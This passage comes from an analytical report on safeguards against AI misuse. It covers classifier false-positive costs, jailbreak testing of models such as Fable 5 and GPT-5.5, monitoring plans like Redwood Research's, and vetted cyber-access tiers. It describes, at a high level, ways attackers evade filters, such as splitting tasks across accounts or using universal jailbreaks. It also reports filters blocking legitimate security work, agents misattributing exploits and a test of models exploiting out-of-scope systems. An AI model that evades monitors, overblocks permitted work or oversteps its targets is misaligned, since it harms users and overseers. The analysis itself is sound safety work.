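The averages in the last column don't show the high cost of the final improvement. Going from the middle setting to the strict one blocks another 900 honest requests in every 100,000 and catches only 0.04 more malicious ones, which is 22,500 honest requests blocked for each additional malicious one caught. If a wrongly blocked request costs the customer 10 cents, catching that malicious request costs $2,250. That is too much to stop one more fraudulent email but very little to stop a step towards a biological weapon, so it makes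 sense to set the filters differently for different dangers.

Rerouting makes a strict setting cheaper. If an answer from Opus 4.8 is worth 80% as much to the customer as one from Fable 5, a false positive costs 2 cents instead of 10, and catching the additional malicious request costs $450. Information about accounts also helps. If one request in 100 from a group of flagged accounts is malicious, the strict setting blocks only one honest request from that group for each malicious one it catches.

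The two-stage design reduces computing costs. Suppose the probe flags 97% of malicious requests and 2% of honest ones, and the second model confirms 98% of the flagged malicious requests and 5% of the flagged honest ones. Together they catch 95% of malicious requests and wrongly block 0.1% of honest ones, as in the middle row of the table. If having the second model read a request costs a quarter as much as answering it, checking every request would add 25% to the developer's computing bill. Checking only the 2% that the probe flags adds 0.5%, plus the small cost of the probe.

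Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger the fallback to another model. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, points out that this figure includes real attacks, so it is an upper limit on disruption and doesn't show how many blocks were mistakes. Unless attackers are much more common than people assume, most of the interrupted customers must have been honest.

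A rate per session also can't be compared directly with a rate per request. If every request carried the same independent risk, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests would interrupt about 5% of sessions with 50 requests and 39% of sessions with 500. A filter that seems very accurate per request therefore most affects customers who give agents long tasks, and they are among the most valuable customers.

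Anthropic also counts false positives more narrowly than its customers might. Its system card for Fable 5.1 defines them as uses that the classifier is not meant to block. Fable 5's filters are meant to block security work that could serve attack or defence. If they stop a security firm from testing a client's network, the firm loses legitimate work, but the block is not a false positive by Anthropic's definition.

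At launch, Anthropic called the filters "stricter than would be ideal" in a statement quoted by CyberScoop, and promised to reduce false positives later. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for its research group, said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that some legitimate security work might be rerouted as well. According to its system card, Anthropic put robustness ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner. This let it start earning money from the model earlier, but honest customers had to put up with more interruptions.

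In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argues that this was a good deal for customers. He says Anthropic was never going to sell Mythos to everyone, so customers should compare being sent to Opus 5% of the time with having only Opus. This is right for most customers, who would otherwise have kept using Opus. The argument is weaker for a security researcher whose work the filters nearly always flag, because she gains little from Fable 5 and may find that a competitor's filters allow her work.

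According to Anthropic, the filters on Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 did at launch. But Fable 5.1 was also better at hacking, so Anthropic kept a wider safety margin, which offset part of the improvement. The filters still trigger more often than the lighter ones on Opus 5.

### How long filters last against experts

A universal jailbreak, which works across a class of forbidden requests, is much more useful to a criminal than one that works for a single task. Testers therefore often measure how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests on more than 30 systems, describes two models released six months apart. Using a publicly known weakness, an expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer questions about biological misuse. The second took more than seven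 hours and required a new method. The institute expects a novice to need far longer, but it found weaknesses in every system it tested.

Biology is one of the best-defended subjects. In a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the institute gave typical jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute attributes the difference mostly to how much effort developers put into each defence. More capable models did not resist attacks much better. In one of the institute's comparisons, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models held up.

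Developers later put more work into defences against hacking, with mixed results. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch.

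With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concentrated on the model's own refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers provide further protection. But OpenAI chose the attacks in this test, and an attacker who can try a dozen approaches needs only one to work.

Anthropic published more detail about the attacks on Fable 5's cyber filters. Several testers used a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar filters instead of Fable 5 itself.

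| Tester | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | about 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | no jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | a few hours, then about two days | answers to single questions, then parts of longer tasks |
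| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | five days to adapt an earlier attack, about five more seeking a universal one | one browser exploit and several simpler tasks, none universal |
| 10a Labs | mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | about 20 hours | no jailbreak |

The public bug bounty, which offered to pay outsiders for any weaknesses they found, is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Participants made 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours, an average of one every 36 seconds, so many must have been quick tries. Anthropic notes that they couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The professionals got further in a few days than the public participants did in 1,000 hours.

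The institute's result is the most worrying of these, but it was interim, and testing was still going on when Fable 5 launched. Its testers could not reliably get the model to complete a long agent task, which is what an attacker would most want. The institute also warned against comparing the time it spent on Fable 5 with the time spent on other models, since it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. The difference between two days for Fable 5 and six hours for GPT-5.5 therefore doesn't measure progress.

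Anthropic's own automated tests allow a fairer comparison, because the same attacker faced each model. The attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without trained refusals, could send a target up to 400 messages, break a task into pieces and start again after a block. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its standard filters, but got Fable 5 to complete just 5%. Older models could do these tasks, so Fable 5's low score reflects its safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

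Anthropic expects the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to hold indefinitely. It promises to repair them quickly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Fable 5's safety therefore depends on both the filters and how soon Anthropic learns of a weakness. Anthropic invites researchers to report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for such reports, but a criminal who finds one has good reason to keep it secret.

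Jailbreaks also differ greatly in how much harm they allow, and developers and governments have no agreed scale for their severity. Anthropic proposed one after the June 2026 order that took Fable 5 offline. It later wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is somewhat reassuring, although the company was assessing its own product.

The time an expert needs to get past a filter also doesn't show how much crime the filter prevents. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) finds important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice, partly because developers change their models faster than anyone can test the safeguards under realistic conditions. AISI has suggested testing each safeguard separately, then combining the results with estimates of what the model could help an attacker do. This would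 give an estimate of how much the safeguards slow misuse, but it would depend heavily on assumptions about how many people would try to misuse the model and how soon they would give up.

### Why agents are harder to filter

A classifier that filters a chatbot's output can often identify a harmful answer from that answer alone, because it contains the dangerous information. An agent may do harm through hundreds of small steps, such as listing the computers on a network, reading a settings file and trying a password. Administrators routinely do these things too, so the filter has to detect harm from the combination of steps, and the agent will already have taken some of them by then.

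Fable 5's filters showed this delay on ExploitBench, the Chrome exploit test. They flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but took an average of 27 turns to do so, even though the model was openly doing what the filters are meant to catch. In this test, 27 turns were usually too few to finish an exploit, but an attack that needed only ten turns might finish before the filters reacted.

Classifiers can learn to recognise such patterns. 10a Labs found that Fable 5's filters reacted both to suspicious words and to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces had appeared together. The model can also help. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the parts of a fake political campaign one at a time, presenting each as an ordinary technical question. Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what the user had already assembled through the earlier ones.

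This works only if all the pieces pass through the same conversation. An attacker can split the work across conversations, accounts, or models from different companies. OpenAI says its safeguards now take better account of earlier conversations, but it can't see what a customer asks Anthropic's models or does with a downloaded model on their own computer. Zero data retention makes the problem worse.

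Some attacks on agents come from outsiders rather than the customer, so a filter that checks only the customer's request misses them. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that attackers who planted instructions for an AI system or otherwise tried to trick it succeeded about half the time when given ten tries. Gray Swan's much lower figure for GPT-6 Astra suggests that models have improved, although the two sets of tests differed. A filter that blocks these attacks has to check every web page and document the agent opens, which takes more computing and creates more chances for false alarms.

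Human review of flagged traffic may also be too slow. By the time a reviewer reads a flagged conversation the next morning, a chatbot user may have copied out some dangerous advice, but an agent could have tried to break into hundreds of companies. The developer can stop an agent automatically as soon as a classifier flags its activity, but every false positive then interrupts an honest customer's work before anyone has checked it.

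### Managing misuse without a robust model

Since every model has weaknesses, a developer might try to make attacks risky instead of impossible. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, sets out a plan for doing this. It dates from when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the leading models, and it assumes that future models would be no harder to jailbreak than those two.

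In the plan for biology, the developer first removes dangerous biology from the main model's training text. It then trains a second version with this knowledge and sells it separately, at perhaps five times the price, to customers who prove their identity with a passport or something similar. Several different classifiers monitor the traffic. Some might check only the requests and others only the answers, which makes it hard to get past all of them at once. Biology experts read the most suspicious conversations, and if they find evidence of an attempted attack, the developer bans the customer and informs the police.

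Redwood's main argument is that the developer has to catch only one of the many requests an attacker makes. Suppose that building a biological weapon takes 100 requests, that the developer can afford to have experts check the most suspicious 0.1% of all requests, and that each malicious request has a 5% chance of being checked. The chance that all 100 escape is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the developer has a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker before he finishes, even though its classifiers miss 95% of his requests.

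The result depends heavily on the two numbers that Redwood assumed.

| Requests the attacker needs | Chance of catching each one | Chance of catching him before he finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 30 | 5% | 78.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% |

Redwood Research acknowledges the first weakness. The plan protects much less if an attacker needs only a few very good answers, perhaps between one and 30. Redwood considers this unlikely for biological weapons, because non-experts would probably need many hours of advice. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 give this some support, because testers found the model most useful to people who already had expertise. But a team of experts might need fewer answers than a group of novices, and could more easily disguise its questions as ordinary research.

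A more serious problem is that the calculation treats each request as an independent chance of being caught. An attacker with a good universal jailbreak may fool the classifiers every time or not at all. If one attacker in ten has a method that none of the classifiers recognises, one in ten will succeed however many requests they need, and the 99.4% would fall to about 90%. Using several different classifiers reduces this danger only if they don't share weaknesses.

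An attacker can look for such a method on downloaded models without risking his account. Redwood anticipates this and would let its own testers do the same. It would consider the plan successful only if teams of biologists and AI specialists had a very high chance of being caught when they tried to send about 50 varied requests about biological weapons.

Most published tests measure only whether the attacker can get an answer. In the public bug bounty, participants failed about 100,000 times and could keep trying. A real attacker who failed that often on one account would give the developer plenty of chances to notice and ban him. The published times may therefore make jailbreaking look easier than it would be for a criminal, at least where the developer watches accounts closely and can keep banned customers out.

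Keeping banned attackers out requires identity checks. Suppose an attacker spreads his 100 requests over ten accounts. The developer still has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one account, but each has a 60% chance of going unnoticed, so on average six of the ten will complete their requests. A ban works only if the developer can tell that the accounts belong to the same person. Redwood acknowledges that a developer may not be able to demand a passport from every customer of its main product.

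Human checks are affordable for a small, expensive service but less so for a popular one. At a million requests a day, checking 0.1% means reading 1,000 conversations. If each takes five minutes, that is about 83 hours of expert work a day. Redwood suggests checking only the most suspicious 0.01% on the main product. It also thinks developers should tell customers that requests to powerful models are not private. This lack of privacy is a commercial drawback, as customers' dislike of Fable 5's data retention shows.

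The plan for hacking is less strict because thousands of people already hack for a living. Redwood expected AI mainly to make their labour cheaper, so each malicious request would do only limited damage. It estimated that a developer aiming to keep total damage below $100 million might be able to tolerate 100,000 malicious requests, which implies about $1,000 of damage per request.

Agents have made this estimate look doubtful. A single instruction can now start an attack that runs for hours, and the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 took over a whole simulated company network in six of ten attempts. One such attack on a real company, even a poorly defended one, could easily cost the company far more than $1,000. A developer using Redwood's method today would have to count an agent's steps or completed attacks instead of the customer's requests.

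Redwood was right that a developer could hardly remove hacking skill from its main model. Its central point, that a filter gets repeated chances to catch an attacker, still applies to long tasks. The filters on Fable 5 flagged ExploitBench attempts after 27 turns on average. That is equivalent to roughly a 4% chance per turn, close to Redwood's assumption of 5%. Even a filter this weak would almost certainly flag a 300-turn task, unless the attacker had found a way to hide the whole task from it.

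### When a partial safeguard makes a sale possible

A safeguard that works most of the time can still do harm if it leads a developer to sell a model it would otherwise have withheld. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the "dangerous valley" in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. A developer won't sell an obviously dangerous model, because a disaster would ruin its own business, and a very safe model is good for everyone. A model between these extremes may be safe enough for the developer to profit from selling it but too dangerous for society.

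Suppose a developer would earn $1 billion from selling a model, and the total benefit, including what customers gain, would be $3 billion. A disaster would cost $100 billion, of which the developer would bear $5 billion. The developer gains from selling if the chance of a disaster is below 20% ($1 billion / $5 billion), but society gains only if it is below 3% ($3 billion / $100 billion).

Suppose the chance is 30% without safeguards, so the developer keeps the model off the market. A filter that cuts the chance to 10% makes the sale profitable, but society then expects to lose $10 billion for a $3 billion benefit. Even though the filter removes two-thirds of the danger, society is $7 billion worse off than if the developer had never built the filter. A filter that cut the chance to 2% would leave society $1 billion better off.

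Fable 5 fits the first part of this argument. Anthropic says its new filters made a general release possible, and without them it would presumably have kept selling the model only to vetted partners. Whether the release put society in the valley is much harder to judge, because attackers already had other strong models, including GPT-5.5. Fable 5 adds danger only to the extent that attackers could do more with it than they could without it.

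The example also assumes that the developer knows the odds. Guest and colleagues warn that safeguards can create a false sense of security, leading a company to sell a model because it overestimates its filters. They recommend outside audits and a licensing system that would let a regulator block a sale whose risks society would not accept. Outsiders tested Fable 5's filters before launch, but Anthropic itself decided that the results were good enough.

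Defenders of wide sale can reply that a developer learns how to stop misuse by selling models while the harm from mistakes is still tolerable, because a company that had never sold them would have no cases to study. Redwood makes a version of this argument. It expects developers to study the attackers they catch and tighten their safeguards if there are too many. It suggests that if the police have more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with a developer's models, the developer should shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

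Guest and colleagues accept part of this reply. They suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not do more to restrain its Bing chatbot, because its strange behaviour made many people aware of the problem without doing much harm. They also advise developers to sell access through an API so that they can correct such mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute adds that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay when criminals get a dangerous ability cheaply, which gives defenders time to prepare.

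The reply is strongest for hacking, where most failures are limited and leave traces. If someone uses Fable 5 to break into a company, investigators may be able to find out how, and Anthropic can change its filters before the next attack. The reply is much weaker for biological weapons, because the first attack that the filters miss could be a disaster. A developer therefore has good reason to accept far more false positives in biology than in hacking, even if it loses biologists as customers.

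## Selling the strongest models only to vetted customers

A developer that loses biologists or security engineers to strict filters can win some of them back by verifying their identities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company began checking customers in February because someone who asks a model to find the vulnerabilities in "my code" could use the answer to fix the code or break into it, and the wording alone doesn't show which.

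The market for vetted access is smaller than the general market, but some of its customers are very large. OpenAI reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in its work with the company's cybersecurity models.

### Two ways of choosing customers

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, giving about 40 organisations it had chosen access to Claude Mythos Preview, which nobody else could buy. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, credits Glasswing with showing the public how far models had come. According to its *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence* (2026), the best models can now help find flaws and judge whether an attacker could exploit them, and can increasingly help write the repairs.

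A developer that chooses its customers can start with organisations whose software many other people use, so that each fix protects far more people than the customer. It also has few customers to monitor. But it will overlook some good defenders, who have no obvious way to get access.

OpenAI takes applications instead. It began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot, later made it part of a larger programme called Daybreak, and in August 2026 divided access into two tiers, Blue and Red. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI counts "thousands" of security professionals as participants. But when OpenAI launched its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, it offered the model only to selected Red customers, an approach more like Glasswing's.

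### From application to withdrawal

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be an adult with a paid plan. According to OpenAI, she first registers at least two secure ways of signing in, including a physical security key. Her password and emailed codes then stop working, so nobody can sign in with a stolen password. Next she proves her identity. An organisation describes its security work, the tasks it plans to do and the accounts it will use.

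OpenAI then decides whether to approve the applicant based on their identity, the intended use, the risk and how much they could improve other people's security. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval.

An approved organisation's administrator chooses which employees or projects may use Daybreak, and requests sent with the setting off still get the ordinary filters. GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval, and OpenAI accepts requests for it only from network addresses the customer has registered, which makes a stolen login less useful elsewhere.

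Under the terms, customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for their own clients. Approval doesn't exempt customers from data retention. Customers with a separate zero-retention agreement must set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

OpenAI can withdraw access, as it can for any model it hosts. It gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to get a security key or lose their access. It will also remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier security model, from its API on 1 February 2027. But customers who lose access keep any exploits they have already written and saved.

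These checks are much better at establishing who the customer is than whose computers the customer is about to attack. OpenAI relies partly on a signed declaration that the computers' owner has permitted the work. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company accepts that it needs more confidence about both the targets and the permission before it can open access much further.

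### One request at different tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published an example of what a customer gains from vetting. A user asks for a demonstration exploit for a serious, publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A defender might want the exploit to check that a repair works.

When a user asks for an exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 either blocks the request or offers something safer, such as a program that checks whether a site runs an affected version of the software. For a vetted customer, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. If that customer then asks it to run the exploit against a named website, GPT-5.5 declines and suggests safer checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, builds a tool to do it.

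In OpenAI's example, the tool then breaks into the practice server, not the named website. The exchange doesn't show the model checking who owns the website. At that tier, OpenAI relies on choosing honest customers and monitoring what they do.

In August OpenAI measured the difference across a set of advanced requests, such as how to get around a login or combine several flaws into one attack (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

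| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the separate filters that screen Sol's cybersecurity requests, but this barely changes the test result because Sol itself has learned to refuse this kind of work. OpenAI had to train another model to lift those refusals. The test measures how often a model agrees to help, and OpenAI built it from the requests most likely to be refused. It is therefore a poor guide to the code reviews and malware analysis that make up most defenders' work, where Blue should help far more.

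Until November, Red customers were mainly paying for fewer refusals. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber had more specialized training but was not clearly stronger than Sol. On ExploitBench, the Chrome exploit test, Sol did better within the standard limit of 300 turns.

With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI now withholds skill as well as permission from the general market. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as a major advance in finding and repairing flaws, and the company says it beats GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026)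 reports that it found 40.3% of the flaws in a test on websites, compared with 32% for Astra. A jailbreak of Astra would therefore not give an attacker everything that a Red customer can buy.

In late November 2026 the tiers worked as follows.

| Access | Who can apply | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Special security models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no application | ordinary filters | ordinary filters | none |
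| Blue | individuals and organisations | fewer refusals | ordinary filters | none |
| Red | businesses only | fewer refusals | fewer refusals | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with further approval |

Blue customers therefore get no special treatment on OpenAI's strongest general models. Before Astra's launch in September, OpenAI said its advanced security features would go first to a group of testers and then to Blue customers. More than two months later, Blue customers still did not have them.

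### What the models have found for defenders

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated all 81 as high severity and has released fixes for many of them. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer speaking in support of OpenAI's launch, said that several generations of leading models had been used to strengthen the browser before GPT-6 Cyber found more flaws.

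The largest result concerns Linux, the operating system that runs most cloud servers and, in modified form, Android phones. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run in which groups of AI agents searched the Linux kernel, the core of the system, for flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. An attacker can exploit such a flaw only if they already have some access to the machine, for example through a stolen account.

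Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the steps. The first agents picked the parts of the Linux kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of its more than 40 million lines of code. A second group read that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. A third group tried to trigger each one on isolated machines and succeeded with 1,724. The last agents wrote 1,169 working exploits, which OpenAI grouped by cause into 948 separate flaws. The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices, or about $1,280 per flaw.

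In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these used a different flaw from the intended one. OpenAI then added an independent check. It also compared the results with those of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced exploits for less than a fifth as many flaws with the same system, according to ETV Bharat, so most of the gain came from the model itself.

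Repairs took much longer than discovery. When OpenAI finished its ten days of scanning and analysis, the kernel's maintainers had repaired 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing repairs for 43. At that point, 299 of the flaws were already being discussed publicly, where attackers could read about them. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the owners had patched everything, but these figures and ETV Bharat's account of repairs still in progress make that very doubtful.

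OpenAI's own staff did the Firefox and Linux work. The results are good evidence of what GPT-6 Cyber can do, but weaker evidence for selling it, because a developer could find and report flaws like these without any customers.

Government agencies in Europe provide better evidence about vetted customers. The Polish cybersecurity team CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software from the router maker MikroTik. Its researchers tested each finding on real devices and, after MikroTik released fixes, confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks the team had already seen. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found four flaws in software that EU institutions use. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that the worst could have let an attacker take over accounts in a program for tracking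 security flaws.

ENISA and CERT-EU, the security team of the EU's institutions, then reviewed 27 software projects with several companies' models, including OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's account of their November report, the projects' maintainers had assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. This rate is impressive, especially since the maintainers would have to fix the flaws they confirmed. But it covers only assessed findings, and the people running the review may have discarded weaker ones first. Because the review used several companies' models, the rate also doesn't measure how well any one company's model did.

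By contrast, OpenSSL, an open-source project whose encryption software protects much of the internet's traffic, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that it received just over 400 reports of flaws in a year. Of these, 43, or about one in ten, led to a published security notice. The two rates measure different things, since a finding can be correct but too minor for a notice, and OpenSSL accepts reports from anyone. Still, the difference suggests that the user's skill and care matter a great deal, which is an argument for choosing customers.

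Vetted customers also add to maintainers' workload. OpenSSL received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives up to 70. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says maintainers used to struggle with worthless AI-written reports but now have too many good ones. He dates the change to spring 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI opened their restricted programmes. In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security mailing list almost unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

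A developer can reduce this burden by requiring customers or its own partners to check findings before sending them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a scheme with the security firm Trail of Bits in which engineers review the models' findings before a project's volunteers see them. This costs money and slows the work, but a few reports with tested repairs protect users better than many that nobody has time to read.

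### How a vetted customer can become dangerous

Vetting works only while the person using the model is the one the developer checked. An employee might lend an account to a colleague, a thief might take over a customer's computer, or someone inside a respectable company might misuse the model. The risk grows with the number of users. Suppose, for illustration, that each user has a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of an account. On average, one account would then be lost each year for every 1,000 users, or one for every 10,000 if better security reduced the chance to 0.01%.

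| Users | At least one lost account a year, 0.1% each | At least one lost account a year, 0.01% each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | 18.1% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39.3% |

Selling to 40 customers instead of 5,000 reduces risk less than it appears to if each customer is a company with many users. If 50 employees at each of the 40 companies use the model, the programme has 2,000 users, and the developer should expect to lose an account in most years. Security keys help a great deal, but the table treats each loss as independent, so it overstates their benefit if many customers depend on the same supplier and an attacker breaks into that supplier.

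The developer has to monitor vetted accounts too. OpenAI still blocks some clearly malicious work for vetted customers, such as stealing passwords or deploying malware on other people's systems. With GPT-6 Cyber, it added protection against stolen logins and monitoring for actions outside a customer's permission. But ordinary security testing looks so much like an attack that a careful intruder is harder to detect in a security firm's account than in the account of a business that doesn't do such testing.

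A test by Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, shows what such an intruder could gain. Dragos gave OpenAI's models access to a mock power plant with almost no information about it. The models worked out which machines controlled the equipment and found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the plant's protective switches. OpenAI says it improved its safeguards afterwards.

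A model trained to attack would also be especially harmful if it exceeded its task. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would exploit a tempting system outside its permitted targets. Without special safety instructions, the model left that system alone in 99.93% of runs, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber left it alone in every run when given the instructions. However, OpenAI had trained the new model partly on a simulation of the Hugging Face attack, so it may do better on tests that resemble that attack than in unanticipated situations.

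### When a government chooses

In Glasswing and Daybreak, the companies decided whom to trust. In June the US government overrode that choice by barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban kept both models offline for everyone until Anthropic began restoring access in stages in July.

The jailbreak of Fable 5 apparently triggered the order, but the order's focus on foreigners suggests that officials also worried about other countries' spies and criminals. That is a reasonable concern about a model this good at hacking. But nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, since a rule like this excludes even a European security agency while still giving American thieves access.

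OpenAI faced a milder form of the same pressure when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, which went first to about 20 customers that the government had approved. OpenAI describes the arrangement more gently, saying that it showed officials its plans before the launch and, at their request, began with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It then sold the model more widely.

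Sam Altman of OpenAI and Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to the government's role in these decisions. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, claimed that Fable posed no risks beyond those of other public models. If he is right, the order deprived honest customers of a product and barely inconvenienced attackers.

His claim is convincing if the jailbreak did no more than Anthropic says, because other models on sale could also read code and repair its flaws. It would be much less convincing if a jailbreak had unlocked all the model's capabilities, since Fable 5 without its filters is in effect Mythos 5. A government that can't quickly tell how much a jailbreak has exposed may prefer to halt all access while it investigates, but that harms customers.

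Clubic reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent months asking OpenAI for access before the EU got it in July. By September it was also testing Mythos 5, though not the newest version of Mythos. Vincent Strubel, who heads the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told Clubic that certified cloud services can protect Europe from having a service switched off, but can't guarantee access to a technology if another government blocks its export. A foreign government may therefore hesitate to rely on a developer's model even after passing every vetting check.

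Neither the developer nor a government is obviously better at choosing customers. A government may know that an applicant is under investigation, while the developer sees how each customer uses the model and can close an account within minutes. Self-interest may also distort either's choice, since the developer wants large customers and a government may want to favour its own companies. Whoever decides, published criteria and a way to appeal would help an honest applicant who was turned down.

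### Winners, small defenders and open-weight models

A security company with access to the best model has an advantage over one without it. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not solved after weeks of occasional effort. This praise comes from OpenAI's own announcement, but even half that gain would let a firm charge less than its competitors or take on more clients.

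OpenAI's terms make the choice of partners even more important. An ordinary Red customer's staff may test a client's network with permission, but the company can't build the model into a product it sells unless it joins a separate partner programme. Through that programme, OpenAI invites security firms to combine its models with their own products and customer relationships. OpenAI also makes Codex Security, a tool that finds and repairs flaws, so it is deciding how much access to give companies that may compete with it.

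None of this shows that OpenAI has treated anyone unfairly. Any developer that restricts a dangerous model has to refuse some applicants, and it makes sense to start with firms that protect millions of people. The companies can also argue that a larger programme does less to favour some firms over others. That is true of Daybreak, which has thousands of members, but not of the selected group with access to GPT-6 Cyber. A firm that OpenAI refuses can try Anthropic, but with only two or three suppliers, it has few alternatives.

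Small defenders have more trouble. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them were facing high refusal rates from all the leading models. A researcher who works alone can apply for Blue but not for Red. A hospital or a water company might qualify for Red but have nobody with the skill to use it. Few organisations of that size could spend $1.2 million on a scan like the one OpenAI ran on Linux.

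OpenAI has responded mainly with money. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it commits $1 billion to cheaper access, training, technical help and partnerships for organisations that run essential services. It had started in February with $10 million in credits. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI launches Daybreak for frontline defenders*, reports that the programme is meant for operators with few security resources and will begin in the United States, and that OpenAI intends to spend the money within six months. An OpenAI researcher also told reporters that the company was using a significant amount of its computing power to repair open-source software for free.

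The subsidy should do real good, but it also helps OpenAI win customers. If OpenAI counts the access at its usual prices, the commitment costs it less than $1 billion. When the money runs out, a water company that has built its security routine around Daybreak will probably have to start paying or go back to weaker tools. Training may prove more valuable than access, because staff keep what they have learned.

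Small organisations can also benefit without using the model directly. OpenAI points them to partners that offer its security models through tools and services they already use. A small hospital gains more from a supplier that repairs its software than from a list of flaws it can't repair itself. These services make the lack of direct access less serious, though they give even more business to the partners OpenAI has chosen.

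According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Blue leave them worse off than criminals who avoid vetting by using open-weight models with the refusals trained out. OpenAI itself gave the coming spread of such models as a reason for launching the programme in February. ENISA (2026) warns that leading models are already shortening the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it. In July the agency expected that open-weight models might reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months, according to CISO Community (2026).

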